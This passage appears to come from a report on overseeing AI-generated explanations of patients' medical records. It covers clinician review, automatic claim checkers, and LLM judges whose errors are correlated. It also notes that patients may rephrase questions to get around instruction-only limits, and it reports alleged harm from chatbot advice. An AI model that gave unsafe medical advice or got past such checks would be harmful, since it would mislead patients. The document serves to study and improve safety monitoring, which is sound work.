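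These results may show the effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. Physicians will also do worse after reading a wrong statement in a textbook or hearing one from a respected colleague. To isolate automation bias, researchers could give all the physicians the same wrong advice, telling half that it came from an AI and half that it came from a colleague. If physicians followed the advice more readily when they thought it came from an AI, the difference would be due to the source. The trial also had no group without advice, so its 14-point difference may combine the harm from bad advice with the benefit of the good advice the other group received.

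The right remedy depends on why a doctor let an error through. A warning might make clinicians more sceptical if they defer to the machine, but if they lack the right information, they need the record in front of them and time to read it. The trial suggests that even a fairly long training course leaves much of the problem in place. But it tested diagnosis with optional advice, whereas a reviewer always receives a finished text.

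### How clinicians use drafts in practice

Clinicians in real hospitals have been choosier than the simulation suggested. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, seven of them in live systems. All seven used GPT-4 inside Epic's record software. The table's figures for the pilots by Garcia, English, Afshar and Tai-Seale, each with colleagues, come from this review.

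The table also includes Groningen and a large health system in New York. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024, when they received more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

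| Pilot | People with access | How often they used the draft | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | 162 clinicians | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| English and colleagues | 119 physicians, nurses and other staff | 12% | No figure |
| Afshar and colleagues | 27 physicians, later 44 staff including nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | No figure |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 52 physicians | No figure | Longer reading, no change in reply time |
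| New York | 75 health professionals | 19.4% | 331 seconds with the draft, 355 without |
| Groningen | 100 clinicians | 58% | 153 seconds with the draft, 157 without |

In New York, clinicians who used a draft replied about 7% faster, but they often lost that time reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts. The tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions to the model.

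In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording took a median of 74 seconds to write the reply, compared with 88 seconds for those who began with a blank page. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they started, compared with 34, so the total time was practically the same. The 58% is also less impressive than it sounds, because only 227 of all 919 replies (25%) kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording.

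Use in Groningen also varied by specialty, from 21% of replies in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, although orthopaedics had only 27 messages. Every specialty used the same instructions for the model, a practice Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest changing. The type of message probably matters too. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-generated messages to patients on par with clinicians* reports that an earlier study at NYU singled out drafts about laboratory results as needing more work, which is a concern for tools that explain results.

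Low use could mean that clinicians review drafts and discard the poor ones, or that they don't read them, and the pilots can't fully distinguish the two. In Afshar and colleagues' pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit them. The simulation, in which 35% to 45% of participants sent faulty drafts unedited, may therefore overstate how readily clinicians accept drafts at work. But much of the editing in these pilots was done because the drafts needed it. As models improve, clinicians will have less reason to edit drafts and perhaps to read them closely.

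Clinicians often like the tools even when they save no time. In the Stanford pilot, clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion fell, but their reading and writing times didn't. A draft may make it easier to start a reply or find a kind opening sentence. It may also replace some of the clinician's own thinking. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include in their review, radiation oncologists' replies became more consistent when they had AI assistance. This consistency is good if the draft contains what every patient should hear, but if the draft leaves something out, every clinician may leave it out too.

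### Why editing takes so long

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, estimates how much of a model's draft reply clinicians could keep. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care teams, from 2020 to 2024. They trained the models on nearly all of these and ran tests on sets of 100 to 300 messages. The hospital doesn't allow the models to answer live messages, so the researchers estimated edits rather than timing clinicians.

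They took a reply that a clinician had written and compared it, sentence by sentence, with an AI draft for the same message. A small language model did the matching and agreed with human experts 96% of the time. The comparison gives two numbers. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that she would keep. The researchers combine them into a score:

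edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the clinician wants to send four sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match hers. Recall is 2 out of 4 (50%), precision is 2 out of 10 (20%), and the score is about 0.29. She has to delete eight sentences and write two, which is ten steps. If nothing had matched, she would have had to delete ten and write four, which is 14 steps. The score equals the reduction from 14 steps to 10, about 29%.

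This baseline makes the draft look more helpful than it is. A clinician who starts with a blank page writes four sentences and deletes none. With the draft, she writes only two, but she has to read ten and delete eight. The score counts deleting and writing equally, although deleting is quicker. Even so, the extra reading and deleting help explain why the pilots found so little time saved.

The best commercial system in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on what good replies contain, scored 0.26. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25 without these instructions. Both models were current or nearly so when the researchers tested them, and far newer than the GPT-4 used in the live pilots. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. So a low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad, since clinicians disagree about what to write. Seegmiller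 and colleagues conclude that models need to adapt to each clinician. This disagreement is probably a smaller problem for explanations of records, because the record determines most of the facts they must contain.

The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in content. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special training did so in only 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment, such as an explanation of a test result, in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet, while the physician asked if she could be pregnant.

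Sarah Preum, who co-led the study, worries that a doctor could become an "AI janitor" who cleans up after the model. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that physicians would benefit substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of a draft. He says the physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that longer drafts can contain errors. This kind of tool may therefore work best for short explanations of routine results.

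### A hundred thousand explanations

Suppose a health system sends 100,000 AI explanations a year and a clinician reviews every draft. At the 0.9% rate for simplified scan reports, 900 drafts would contain a clinically significant error. If reviewers miss two thirds of these, they catch 300, and 600 reach patients. At one minute per draft, close to the 53 seconds of reading in Groningen, the reviews would take about 1,667 hours. This is roughly a year's work for one full-time clinician, or about five and a half hours for each error caught.

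The two rates come from different tasks, so the result is only a rough guide. The 0.9% is the rate of errors models made when simplifying scan reports, while the two-thirds miss rate comes from 20 physicians reviewing four faulty replies to patient messages. A clinician who compares a draft with a three-line report may catch more errors than one who must think of a missing diagnosis. If she missed only a third, 300 errors would reach patients. The 0.9% is also uncertain, and its confidence interval alone gives a range of 600 to 1,500 faulty drafts.

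The error rate could be much higher for replies to patients' questions. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, 100,000 drafts would include about 7,000 dangerous ones, and it would be hard to argue against having clinicians read them first, even if they missed most of the errors.

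How much of the 1,667 hours is extra work depends on what the hospital did before. If its clinicians already wrote a comment on every result, review replaces that work and may add no time. If it released most results without a comment, the hours are mostly extra. Clinicians would recover some of that time, because a patient who understands her result has less reason to write. The Hospitalist cites 2.3 extra minutes in the record system for each additional message. At that rate, 100 reviewed explanations would have to prevent about 43 messages to save as much time as their review takes. A hospital may still think the review worthwhile, since the 300 errors that reviewers catch could include a missed cancer.

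### Making review more than a signature

Software can show the reviewer where errors are most likely. It could highlight any number, side of the body, expression of certainty or follow-up instruction that differs between the draft and the record, along with any statement the record does not support. Omissions are harder to show because the draft contains nothing to highlight, so the software would have to mark the missing sentence in the source record. In the nodule report, it would highlight "Follow-up CT in 6 to 12 months recommended" so that the doctor could immediately see that the draft had left it out.

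A trial of warning signals gives this idea some support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design partly repeated the group's first trial, but this time all the physicians could see flawed advice, and the researchers tested warning signals as a remedy.

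The remedy was a nudge, a cue that steers people's attention without restricting their choice. Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a rough idea of what to expect. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average of three LLMs from different model families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

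The benefit is uncertain and could be quite small. The physicians received both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light also rated each recommendation as a whole, while a reviewer needs to know which sentence to check. And it works only if the other models detect the error. A planted mistake in a diagnosis may be easier to detect than a missing line in an otherwise accurate explanation. If all three models miss the error, the doctor sees a green light on a faulty draft and might check it less carefully than she would have without a signal.

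What the software shows next to an answer can even do harm. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions, with help from an LLM. They improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they were at higher risk of following wrong advice. A hospital that adds highlights or comments to its drafts should therefore test whether these help reviewers catch more errors, as well as whether reviewers like them.

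A simpler measure is to put the source record beside the draft. The clinician then doesn't have to open another window, and she can read the report before the explanation influences her view of it. The Dutch software similarly showed the patient's message with the draft, but the study measured use, editing and time, not errors that clinicians caught. Expectations should be modest, because participants in the simulation by Biro and colleagues also had each patient's message with the draft, and 15 of 20 still failed to flag the ketoacidosis. The source helps only if the reviewer reads it, so the software might show the draft a few seconds after the source, or first ask her to confirm the main finding and the next step.

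A hospital could check whether its reviewers are reading the drafts by planting test errors. The software would occasionally insert a faulty draft, block it from reaching the patient, and immediately tell the clinician whether she caught it. Airport security tests X-ray screeners in the same way, by projecting images of weapons into ordinary luggage. The simulation was in effect one such test, and its result conflicted with the physicians' own sense of safety, since three quarters of them thought the drafts were safe to use.

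Regular tests could also mean that reviewers see errors more often. At a rate of 0.9%, a clinician who reviews 40 drafts a week would see a serious error about once every three weeks. Planting an error in one of every 50 drafts would add nearly one a week. A hospital would need around 85 planted errors to estimate a miss rate of two thirds to within 10 percentage points, which is feasible for a department but slow for an individual doctor. Clinicians may dislike being tested, and a planted error that got past the block would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. The tests would probably need strict technical separation and a promise that managers won't use the results to punish people.

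None of this helps if clinicians have no time to read the drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians handled up to 20 messages a day and spent 50 minutes on their inbox, 37% of it outside working hours. Reviewing 20 explanations at a minute each would add 20 minutes. A hospital can set aside time for review, cap the number of drafts per session, or stop producing drafts that nobody needs. The New York researchers recommend the last option, and their figures support it, since four out of five messages got no reply.

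Record software already logs when a clinician opens a draft and when she sends it, and the Dutch and New York researchers used these logs to measure time. A hospital could use them to find approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the text. A 120-word explanation takes roughly half a minute to read. A clinician who regularly approves such texts after five seconds either has too many to review or sees no point in reviewing them, and a reminder to be careful won't help much in either case.

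Hospitals can also spend less of the same review time on normal results and more on abnormal ones. Suppose 95,000 of the 100,000 explanations concern normal results and the other 5,000 abnormal ones. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each normal result, they have ten and a half minutes for each abnormal one within the 1,667 hours. That would be enough to read the full report, look for an older scan and phone the patient.

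## Oversight when no clinician reads each answer

On Friday evening, a portal assistant or consumer chatbot can explain the nodule report to the woman within seconds. If a clinician had to approve the answer first, she might wait until Monday. Hospitals and AI companies that want to answer immediately have to use other safeguards. They can test the system before launch, restrict what it does, have software check each answer, and read a sample of answers afterwards.

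### Testing before launch

A hospital can learn a lot about an AI system by testing a copy that no patient uses. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment at Johns Hopkins University that is separate from the live record system. The team loaded 6,941 real portal messages from 497 accounts of older adults and tried out GPT-4.1 on tasks such as flagging urgent messages and drafting replies. They estimated the cost at no more than 4.4 US cents per message, or about $300 for the whole set. Having clinicians judge the results would cost more, and the project left that for later. It showed that the setup works but did not establish how accurate the model is.

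OpenAI relies heavily on invented cases. It says hundreds of physicians help it write realistic scenarios and rubrics (lists of what a good answer should do). Every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of difficult health tasks. More than 260 physicians commented on the health feature's answers over 600,000 times during its development, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*. Invented cases are useful for rare dangers that a few thousand real messages might not contain. But someone has to think of the danger first, and invented records are probably tidier than real ones.

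*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for patient-facing health assistants, includes a clinical safety score for each whole conversation. Handling one danger well doesn't make up for missing another. Purely administrative conversations score 4 by default, and an assistant earns a 5 only by actively handling safety well. If most of the test conversations were about appointments, an assistant could average about 4 without facing much medical risk.

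A hospital can also start by having staff supervise the AI's conversations with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), trained staff watched live as patients talked to AMIE, an AI system, before an urgent care visit. After a pilot, the team paused recruitment until staff had reviewed all the data, including the chat transcripts. Supervising every conversation takes about as much staff time as reviewing every answer before release, but a hospital would only need to do it until it had enough transcripts to judge the system.

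### Limits on records and questions

A hospital can avoid some errors by limiting what the assistant does. Vanderbilt Health introduced a limited assistant at one clinic in April and is adding other clinics in stages. It asks the patient a few follow-up questions and drafts a message to the care team, but gives no medical advice. The software gives the model Vanderbilt's triage protocols and national nursing guidelines with each question. The patient can edit a poor draft or send her original words instead, and a clinician will read whatever she sends. The woman with the nodule would still have no explanation until that clinician replied.

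Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT answers medical questions by itself inside the patient portal (TechTarget, *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it*). By contrast, Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

A limit on questions is hard to enforce. The rule "explain, but don't advise" is ambiguous when an answer does both, such as telling the woman that she shouldn't skip her second scan. If the rule is only an instruction to the model, a patient may also get around it by rephrasing her question. A separate program that sorts questions before they reach the model is probably more reliable, though it will also block some harmless ones.

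Limits on records are easier to enforce because software can withhold a document. Emmie can use only what the patient can see in the portal. This protects notes the hospital has chosen to hide, but it relies on the person logged in being the patient.

### Who is reading the answer

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has had a confidential test for a sexually transmitted infection, and her mother knows her password. The mother would have to open the right page to find the test in the record. But if she asks an AI assistant to summarize the year, the answer might mention the test in the first paragraph.

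All 50 US states let minors consent to some kinds of care and give them privacy rights over the related records. Portals therefore offer parents separate proxy accounts that can show less than the teenager's own. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* cites a 2021 study, *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, in which only 0.3% to 10% of teenagers with their own account also had a proxy account attached. The study covered 3,429 teenagers' accounts at three institutions. Guardians had used more than half of the accounts that had sent messages, and this was more common with 13- and 14-year-olds than with 17- and 18-year-olds.

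An LLM can often identify who wrote a message from its text. Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 2,088 messages from teenagers' accounts at Stanford Children's Health in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*. It identified 98.1% of the messages guardians had written, but it also attributed about 68 of the teenagers' own 588 messages to a guardian. A portal that locked the account after every flagged message would therefore lock out many of the patients it was meant to protect. Gleason and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 made the same kind of mistake with adults, attributing a message to a carer when the patient had mentioned a spouse.

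This method works only if the reader writes something. When a mother just taps on a result and reads the explanation, the software has no message to analyze. It would be safer to keep confidential entries out of summaries unless the user asks for them and passes another identity check. *Guiding Principles for Adolescent Web-Based Portal Access Policies* points out that most teenagers rely on their parents to help manage their care, especially with a chronic illness, so shutting parents out altogether would be wrong. If a parent seems to be using the teenager's account, the software could offer to set up a proxy account.

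OpenAI avoids part of this problem by limiting its health feature to adults. But carers also log in as adult patients, such as an elderly parent, and an age limit doesn't prevent that.

### Checking each claim against the record

Software can compare an answer with the source record before the patient sees it. Developers call an answer grounded when each statement is tied to a passage in the record or another named source. An automatic checker splits the answer into short claims, searches the record for passages relevant to each claim, and has an LLM judge whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.

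For an explanation of the nodule report, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the explanation | Closest passage in the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The spot is in the right lung | "right upper lobe" | Supported |
| The spot hasn't grown | "No prior imaging available for comparison" | Contradicted |
| Another scan should follow in 6 to 12 months | "Follow-up CT in 6 to 12 months recommended" | Supported |
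| Most spots of this size are harmless | None | Absent |

The last claim is still true. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) cautions that a statement without a supporting passage isn't necessarily clinically wrong. The checker would need a medical reference for such background, or it would delete the sentence most likely to calm the woman. The second verdict is also debatable, because the report arguably doesn't address growth at all, which would make the claim absent rather than contradicted.

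The best-documented checker of this kind is VeriFact, from Stanford. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested it on summaries of hospital stays for 100 intensive-care patients. Each patient had two summaries, one written by a clinician at the time and one generated for the study by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. VeriFact splits the patient's other notes into facts and stores them in a searchable database. For each claim in a summary, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, with the date and type of note, and the same Llama model judges the claim against them. VeriFact rejected one claim that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock, after finding notes that gave procedures as the reason.

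Three clinicians also judged each of the 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, or roughly two and a half minutes per judgement. For the summaries that Llama wrote, VeriFact's verdict matched the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of shorter claims. The clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The final verdict comes from a majority vote and further discussion, which removes individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than one clinician's verdict. Most statements were also correct, so a checker could score well by approving everything. In a published example, VeriFact approved 27 of 30 claims, and if those verdicts are right, approving all 30 would have scored 90%. The clinicians were much less consistent about doubtful cases, agreeing only 34% of the time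 when at least one of them judged a shorter claim from Llama's summaries "not supported".

VeriFact can't find omissions, because a missing sentence contains no claim to check. A developer could also check whether each fact in the record appears in the explanation. That would work for a three-line report, but most facts in a year of notes don't belong in a short summary, so the checker would raise many false alarms. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, describes a similar problem. OpenAI's o3 model found every omission, but only 18.6% of the omissions it reported were real.

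VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it will approve an explanation that repeats an error in it.

Plain language also makes answers harder to check automatically, because a good explanation deliberately uses different words from the record. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) compared two sets of instructions for a judge that checked clinical notes against 100 conversations between doctors and patients. With strictly literal instructions, the judge flagged 35.2% of the content as made up, while clinicians flagged 10.4%. It flagged a note for using a drug's generic name when the patient had used the brand name. With instructions that allowed for synonyms and reasonable inferences, the judge's rate came within 1.3 percentage points of the clinicians' rate.

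A judge can also be too lenient, especially about certainty. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* instructs its judge to mark a claim as contradicted if it states as fact what the reference only raises as a possibility, or if it hedges what the reference states outright. A checker using this rule would be more likely to notice when "recommended" becomes "you may want to consider".

### When one model checks another

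A judge model from the same company as the writing model may have been trained on much the same text, so it may make the same mistakes. For example, if the writing model misinterprets "No prior imaging available for comparison" as meaning that nothing has changed, the judge may do the same and approve the sentence saying that the nodule has not grown. In VeriFact, the same model was both writer and judge.

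Using a different company's model to check answers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another, it gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

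Adding more judges doesn't solve this either. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation *r* between each pair, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have led to fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the dependence was stronger among the most accurate models. Neither paper tested explanations of medical records, but models seem unlikely to be more independent on that task.

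Judges can also disagree widely. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five recent models look for made-up content in answers from two small models that coach patients on dental hygiene. The share of answers flagged ranged from 3.5% to 39%, depending on the judge and the coach. GPT-6.1 Sol produced the highest figure, and 68% of its flags were confirmed by at least one other judge. Without human verdicts, nobody can tell whether it found more of the made-up content than the other judges or raised more false alarms.

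Fixed rules can be used instead where they are good enough. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that works without an LLM. It breaks text into an item, a property, a value and a time, and compares these with the record. Such a program would detect a change from "6 mm" to "16 mm", but would be of little use with "a tiny mark", which contains no number to compare.

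### Sending only the suspicious texts to a clinician

An imperfect checker can still help clinicians choose which texts to read. In the earlier example, 900 of the 100,000 explanations contain a clinically significant error. A checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag 80% of the faulty texts and correctly pass 90% of the sound ones.

- Faulty texts flagged: 900 × 0.80 = 720
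- Sound texts flagged: 99,100 × 0.10 = 9,910
- Total flagged: 10,630
- Faulty texts missed: 900 − 720 = 180

Only 6.8% of the flagged texts contain a significant error, because sound texts are so much more common. But at a minute each, clinicians would need only 177 hours to read the flagged texts, compared with 1,667 hours for all 100,000. If they missed two thirds of the errors in the texts they read, they would catch 240 by reading only the flagged texts, compared with 300 by reading everything. Selective review would therefore catch 80% as many errors in about a ninth of the time. With the full 1,667 hours, clinicians could spend more than nine minutes on each flagged text.

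The assumed numbers are close to those of a real checker. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) used a method called MedVAL to train models to compare a whole text with its source and grade the risk from 1 to 4. Unlike VeriFact, these models also check for omissions. Twelve physicians graded 840 AI-written texts, including 190 plain-language versions of scan reports, and the researchers compared the models' grades with the physicians'. The table applies some of the resulting rates for telling safe from unsafe texts to the 100,000 explanations, with counts rounded to the nearest ten.

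| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Texts flagged | Faulty texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with MedVAL training | 79.2% | 90.6% | 10,030 | 190 |
| GPT-4o without it | 83.5% | 86.1% | 14,530 | 150 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with MedVAL training | 83.9% | 75.2% | 25,330 | 140 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, without training | 8.6% | 96.0% | 4,040 | 820 |

The last row shows why a hospital should test its checker. The untrained Llama model would flag few texts, which could look reassuring, but it would miss more than 800 of the 900 faulty ones.

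Errors a model makes by accident may be harder to find than these, because planted errors may stand out more. Aali and colleagues instructed the writing model to plant errors of varying severity, and the physicians judged more than half of the resulting texts unsafe, compared with about one in a hundred ordinary scan explanations. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so today's models may do better. But in the study of mental-health chatbots, GPT models used as judges found only 9.3% of the made-up statements.

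Selective review also makes some patients wait. On average, 29 explanations a day would go to a clinician, and some of the patients waiting for them would be reading their raw report on a Friday evening. If the woman learns that normal results come back at once, she may take a delay as bad news, although more than nine in ten flagged explanations contain no significant error.

Software can instead rewrite or block a flagged answer immediately. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system that scores each answer for medical risk and for made-up content, and releases it only if both scores are low. In a test on 200 questions, a version with only the two scores blocked 61% of answers, while the full system released 99.5%. Since the system assigns these scores itself, the 99.5% doesn't measure how many answers were safe. Several example answers also tell the user to consult a healthcare professional,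 which is reasonable advice but doesn't help someone who wants to know what a nodule is.

### Detecting danger signs

A patient may need urgent help even when the explanation matches her record. If the woman asks about her nodule and adds that she has started coughing up blood, the checker has nothing in the CT report to compare this with. The system needs a separate detector for urgent symptoms that reads her messages across the whole conversation, because she may mention the blood several questions before or after she asks about the scan.

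People often play down their symptoms. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses programs that act as patients to test how two chatbots handle this, one for hearing problems in South Africa and the other for diabetes and lifestyle coaching in Kenya. The Kenyan tests cover warning signs in pregnancy, such as vaginal bleeding and reduced movement of the baby, and check that the chatbot still passes them on when the user plays them down. The South African tests also check that the chatbot doesn't raise the alarm over routine questions. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight, but a simulated patient will only play down symptoms in ways someone has thought of.

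A detector is useful only if its warning leads to action. PatientGPT can book an appointment, and Emmie can put a user in the queue for a video visit, according to TechTarget. With a consumer chatbot, the user usually has to act on the warning.

### How many answers an audit needs

Hospitals could try to monitor errors by counting the checker's flags. In the example above, it flags 10.63% of texts although only 0.9% are faulty. *Med-HEAL* (2026), a study of made-up content in medical answers, uses a standard correction for this, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

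true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.0063 ÷ 0.70, or 0.9%. But if the true specificity were 91%, the same flags would imply an error rate of 2.3%. MedVAL's published specificity has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so flags alone can't measure errors this rare, and people have to read a random sample of answers.

An AI system can still make errors even if auditors find none in a sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so statisticians use 3 ÷ *n* as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 100 texts with no errors, the rate could still be 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, auditors need about 3,000 texts if they find no errors, or about 4,700 if they find one.

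Even 3,000 clean texts may not be enough. The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only a third, 3,000 clean texts show only that the error rate is below 0.3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 9,000. Most of the sample is also easy cases. If 5% of results are abnormal, it contains only 150 abnormal ones, and the upper bound on the error rate for those patients is 2%. A hospital would learn more by sampling extra abnormal results, along with some of the texts that the checker passed, about one in 500 of which is faulty in the example.

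Auditing 3,000 texts at one minute each would take 50 hours. VeriFact's clinicians needed two and a half minutes per statement. At that rate, an explanation with ten claims would take 25 minutes to check, and the whole audit would take 1,250 hours. Those clinicians had to search intensive-care records, so checking an explanation against a short scan report would be much quicker.

Developers may also replace the model before the audit is finished. Free ChatGPT users got GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. A good audit result for one model doesn't apply to the other. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) calls for audit logs, records of which version was running, and regular re-testing of any LLM judge in clinical use. The same measures make sense for the model that writes the explanations.

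Someone also has to be allowed to read the conversations. Epic hides Emmie's chats from the care team, but a separate group could still audit them. Removing names isn't enough to make the chats anonymous. In a test, the software at Johns Hopkins found only 95.1% of identifying details, so the researchers continued to treat every real message as confidential.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians audited real conversations without knowing which version of the assistant each patient had used. They rated the gathering of background information as safe in 94.2% of conversations with the visit-preparation version and 97.6% with the control version, a difference that could be due to chance. The study shows that such an audit is feasible, though it wasn't about explaining records.

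### What deployers measure

Epic's published results for Emmie are mostly about customer service. At Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, Emmie cut messages about bills by 58%, and at Ochsner Health in New Orleans, patients used it to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Epic also cites high satisfaction, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, but none of this measures how often Emmie explains a test result wrongly.

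Vanderbilt tracks how patients use its assistant and whether they get an answer sooner. These measures make sense for a tool that only drafts messages, but they wouldn't be enough for one that explains results. OpenAI's tests cover accuracy, safety and whether the chatbot sends people to a doctor when it should. But the scores come from test cases, and the error rate on users' own records may be different.

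No independent error rate for Emmie or Health in ChatGPT on real patients' records appears to be public. Outside researchers have mostly tested related systems. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), for example, tested versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all of which now have successors. Its 222 questions asked for advice rather than an explanation of a record.

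### Error reports and the off switch

Patients can notice some errors that no checker will find. A patient knows whether she had a chest scan four years ago, or whether she has stopped taking a drug that her chart still lists. A thumbs-down button alone doesn't capture this knowledge, so patients should also be able to mark the sentence and say what is wrong with it. The report should go to a named person, together with the answer, the source record and the model version. A lack of reports doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because patients who are falsely reassured by an error won't report it.

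When someone reports a serious error, reviewers need to find out whether other patients received the same one. If an assistant told one patient to ignore a follow-up scan, a search of its logs might find 40 others who were told the same, and the hospital could then contact them. This is harder for a consumer chatbot, whose maker may not know who a user's doctor is. CBS News reported two cases of alleged harm from ChatGPT: a Florida man is suing over advice that he says nearly killed him, and a California teenager died after the chatbot told him a mixture of substances was safe. OpenAI said the version involved in the teenager's case was no longer available.

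Someone also needs the authority to stop the system at the weekend, when patients may be reading results without their doctor. The AMIE researchers planned their pause in advance, so nobody had to argue for it after something had gone wrong. A hospital could also decide in advance which errors will trigger a shutdown, and set up the software so that it can stop explaining scan reports but still handle appointments. If Emmie is off on Saturday, the woman can still paste her report into a chatbot outside the hospital's control, so the notice that replaces Emmie should at least give her a nurse's phone number.

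## Writing explanations that patients can understand and check

Even an explanation that matches the record in every detail is useless to a patient who doesn't understand it. The wording also matters for safety, because the patient is the last person who can notice an error. The woman with the nodule can notice one only if she can tell which statements come from her report and which the model added.

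### Two things called explanation

AI researchers often use "explanation" in another sense, to mean an account of how a model arrived at its output. For example, "The scan shows a small spot in your right lung" explains the record, while an explanation in the researchers' sense would cover why the model wrote "small spot" and not "mass".

One way to get such an account is to calculate feature weights, numbers that estimate how much each word of the input influenced the output. They might show that "6 mm" had a strong influence and "recommended" hardly any. A developer could use this to find out why a model keeps dropping follow-up advice. But the woman wants to know whether "small spot" is a fair description, and she can't learn that from the weights, because "6 mm" could have had just as much influence if the model had written "tiny mark" or "mass".

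Another way is to ask the model for its reasoning. This is easier to read, but the model writes its reasoning by predicting the next word, so the text isn't a record of how it reached the answer. It can sound plausible and still leave out what actually made the difference. If the model has misread the line about prior imaging, it can justify the mistake in clear sentences, and a reader without medical training would have trouble finding the flaw. Step-by-step reasoning did help the radiologists in the experiment on LLM advice, but they could judge the medical claims themselves.

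Patients are usually better off with a good explanation of their record and an easy way to compare it with the original. A patient doesn't need to know how the model works to notice that the explanation leaves out a second scan that her report recommends.

### Plain words and the reading grade

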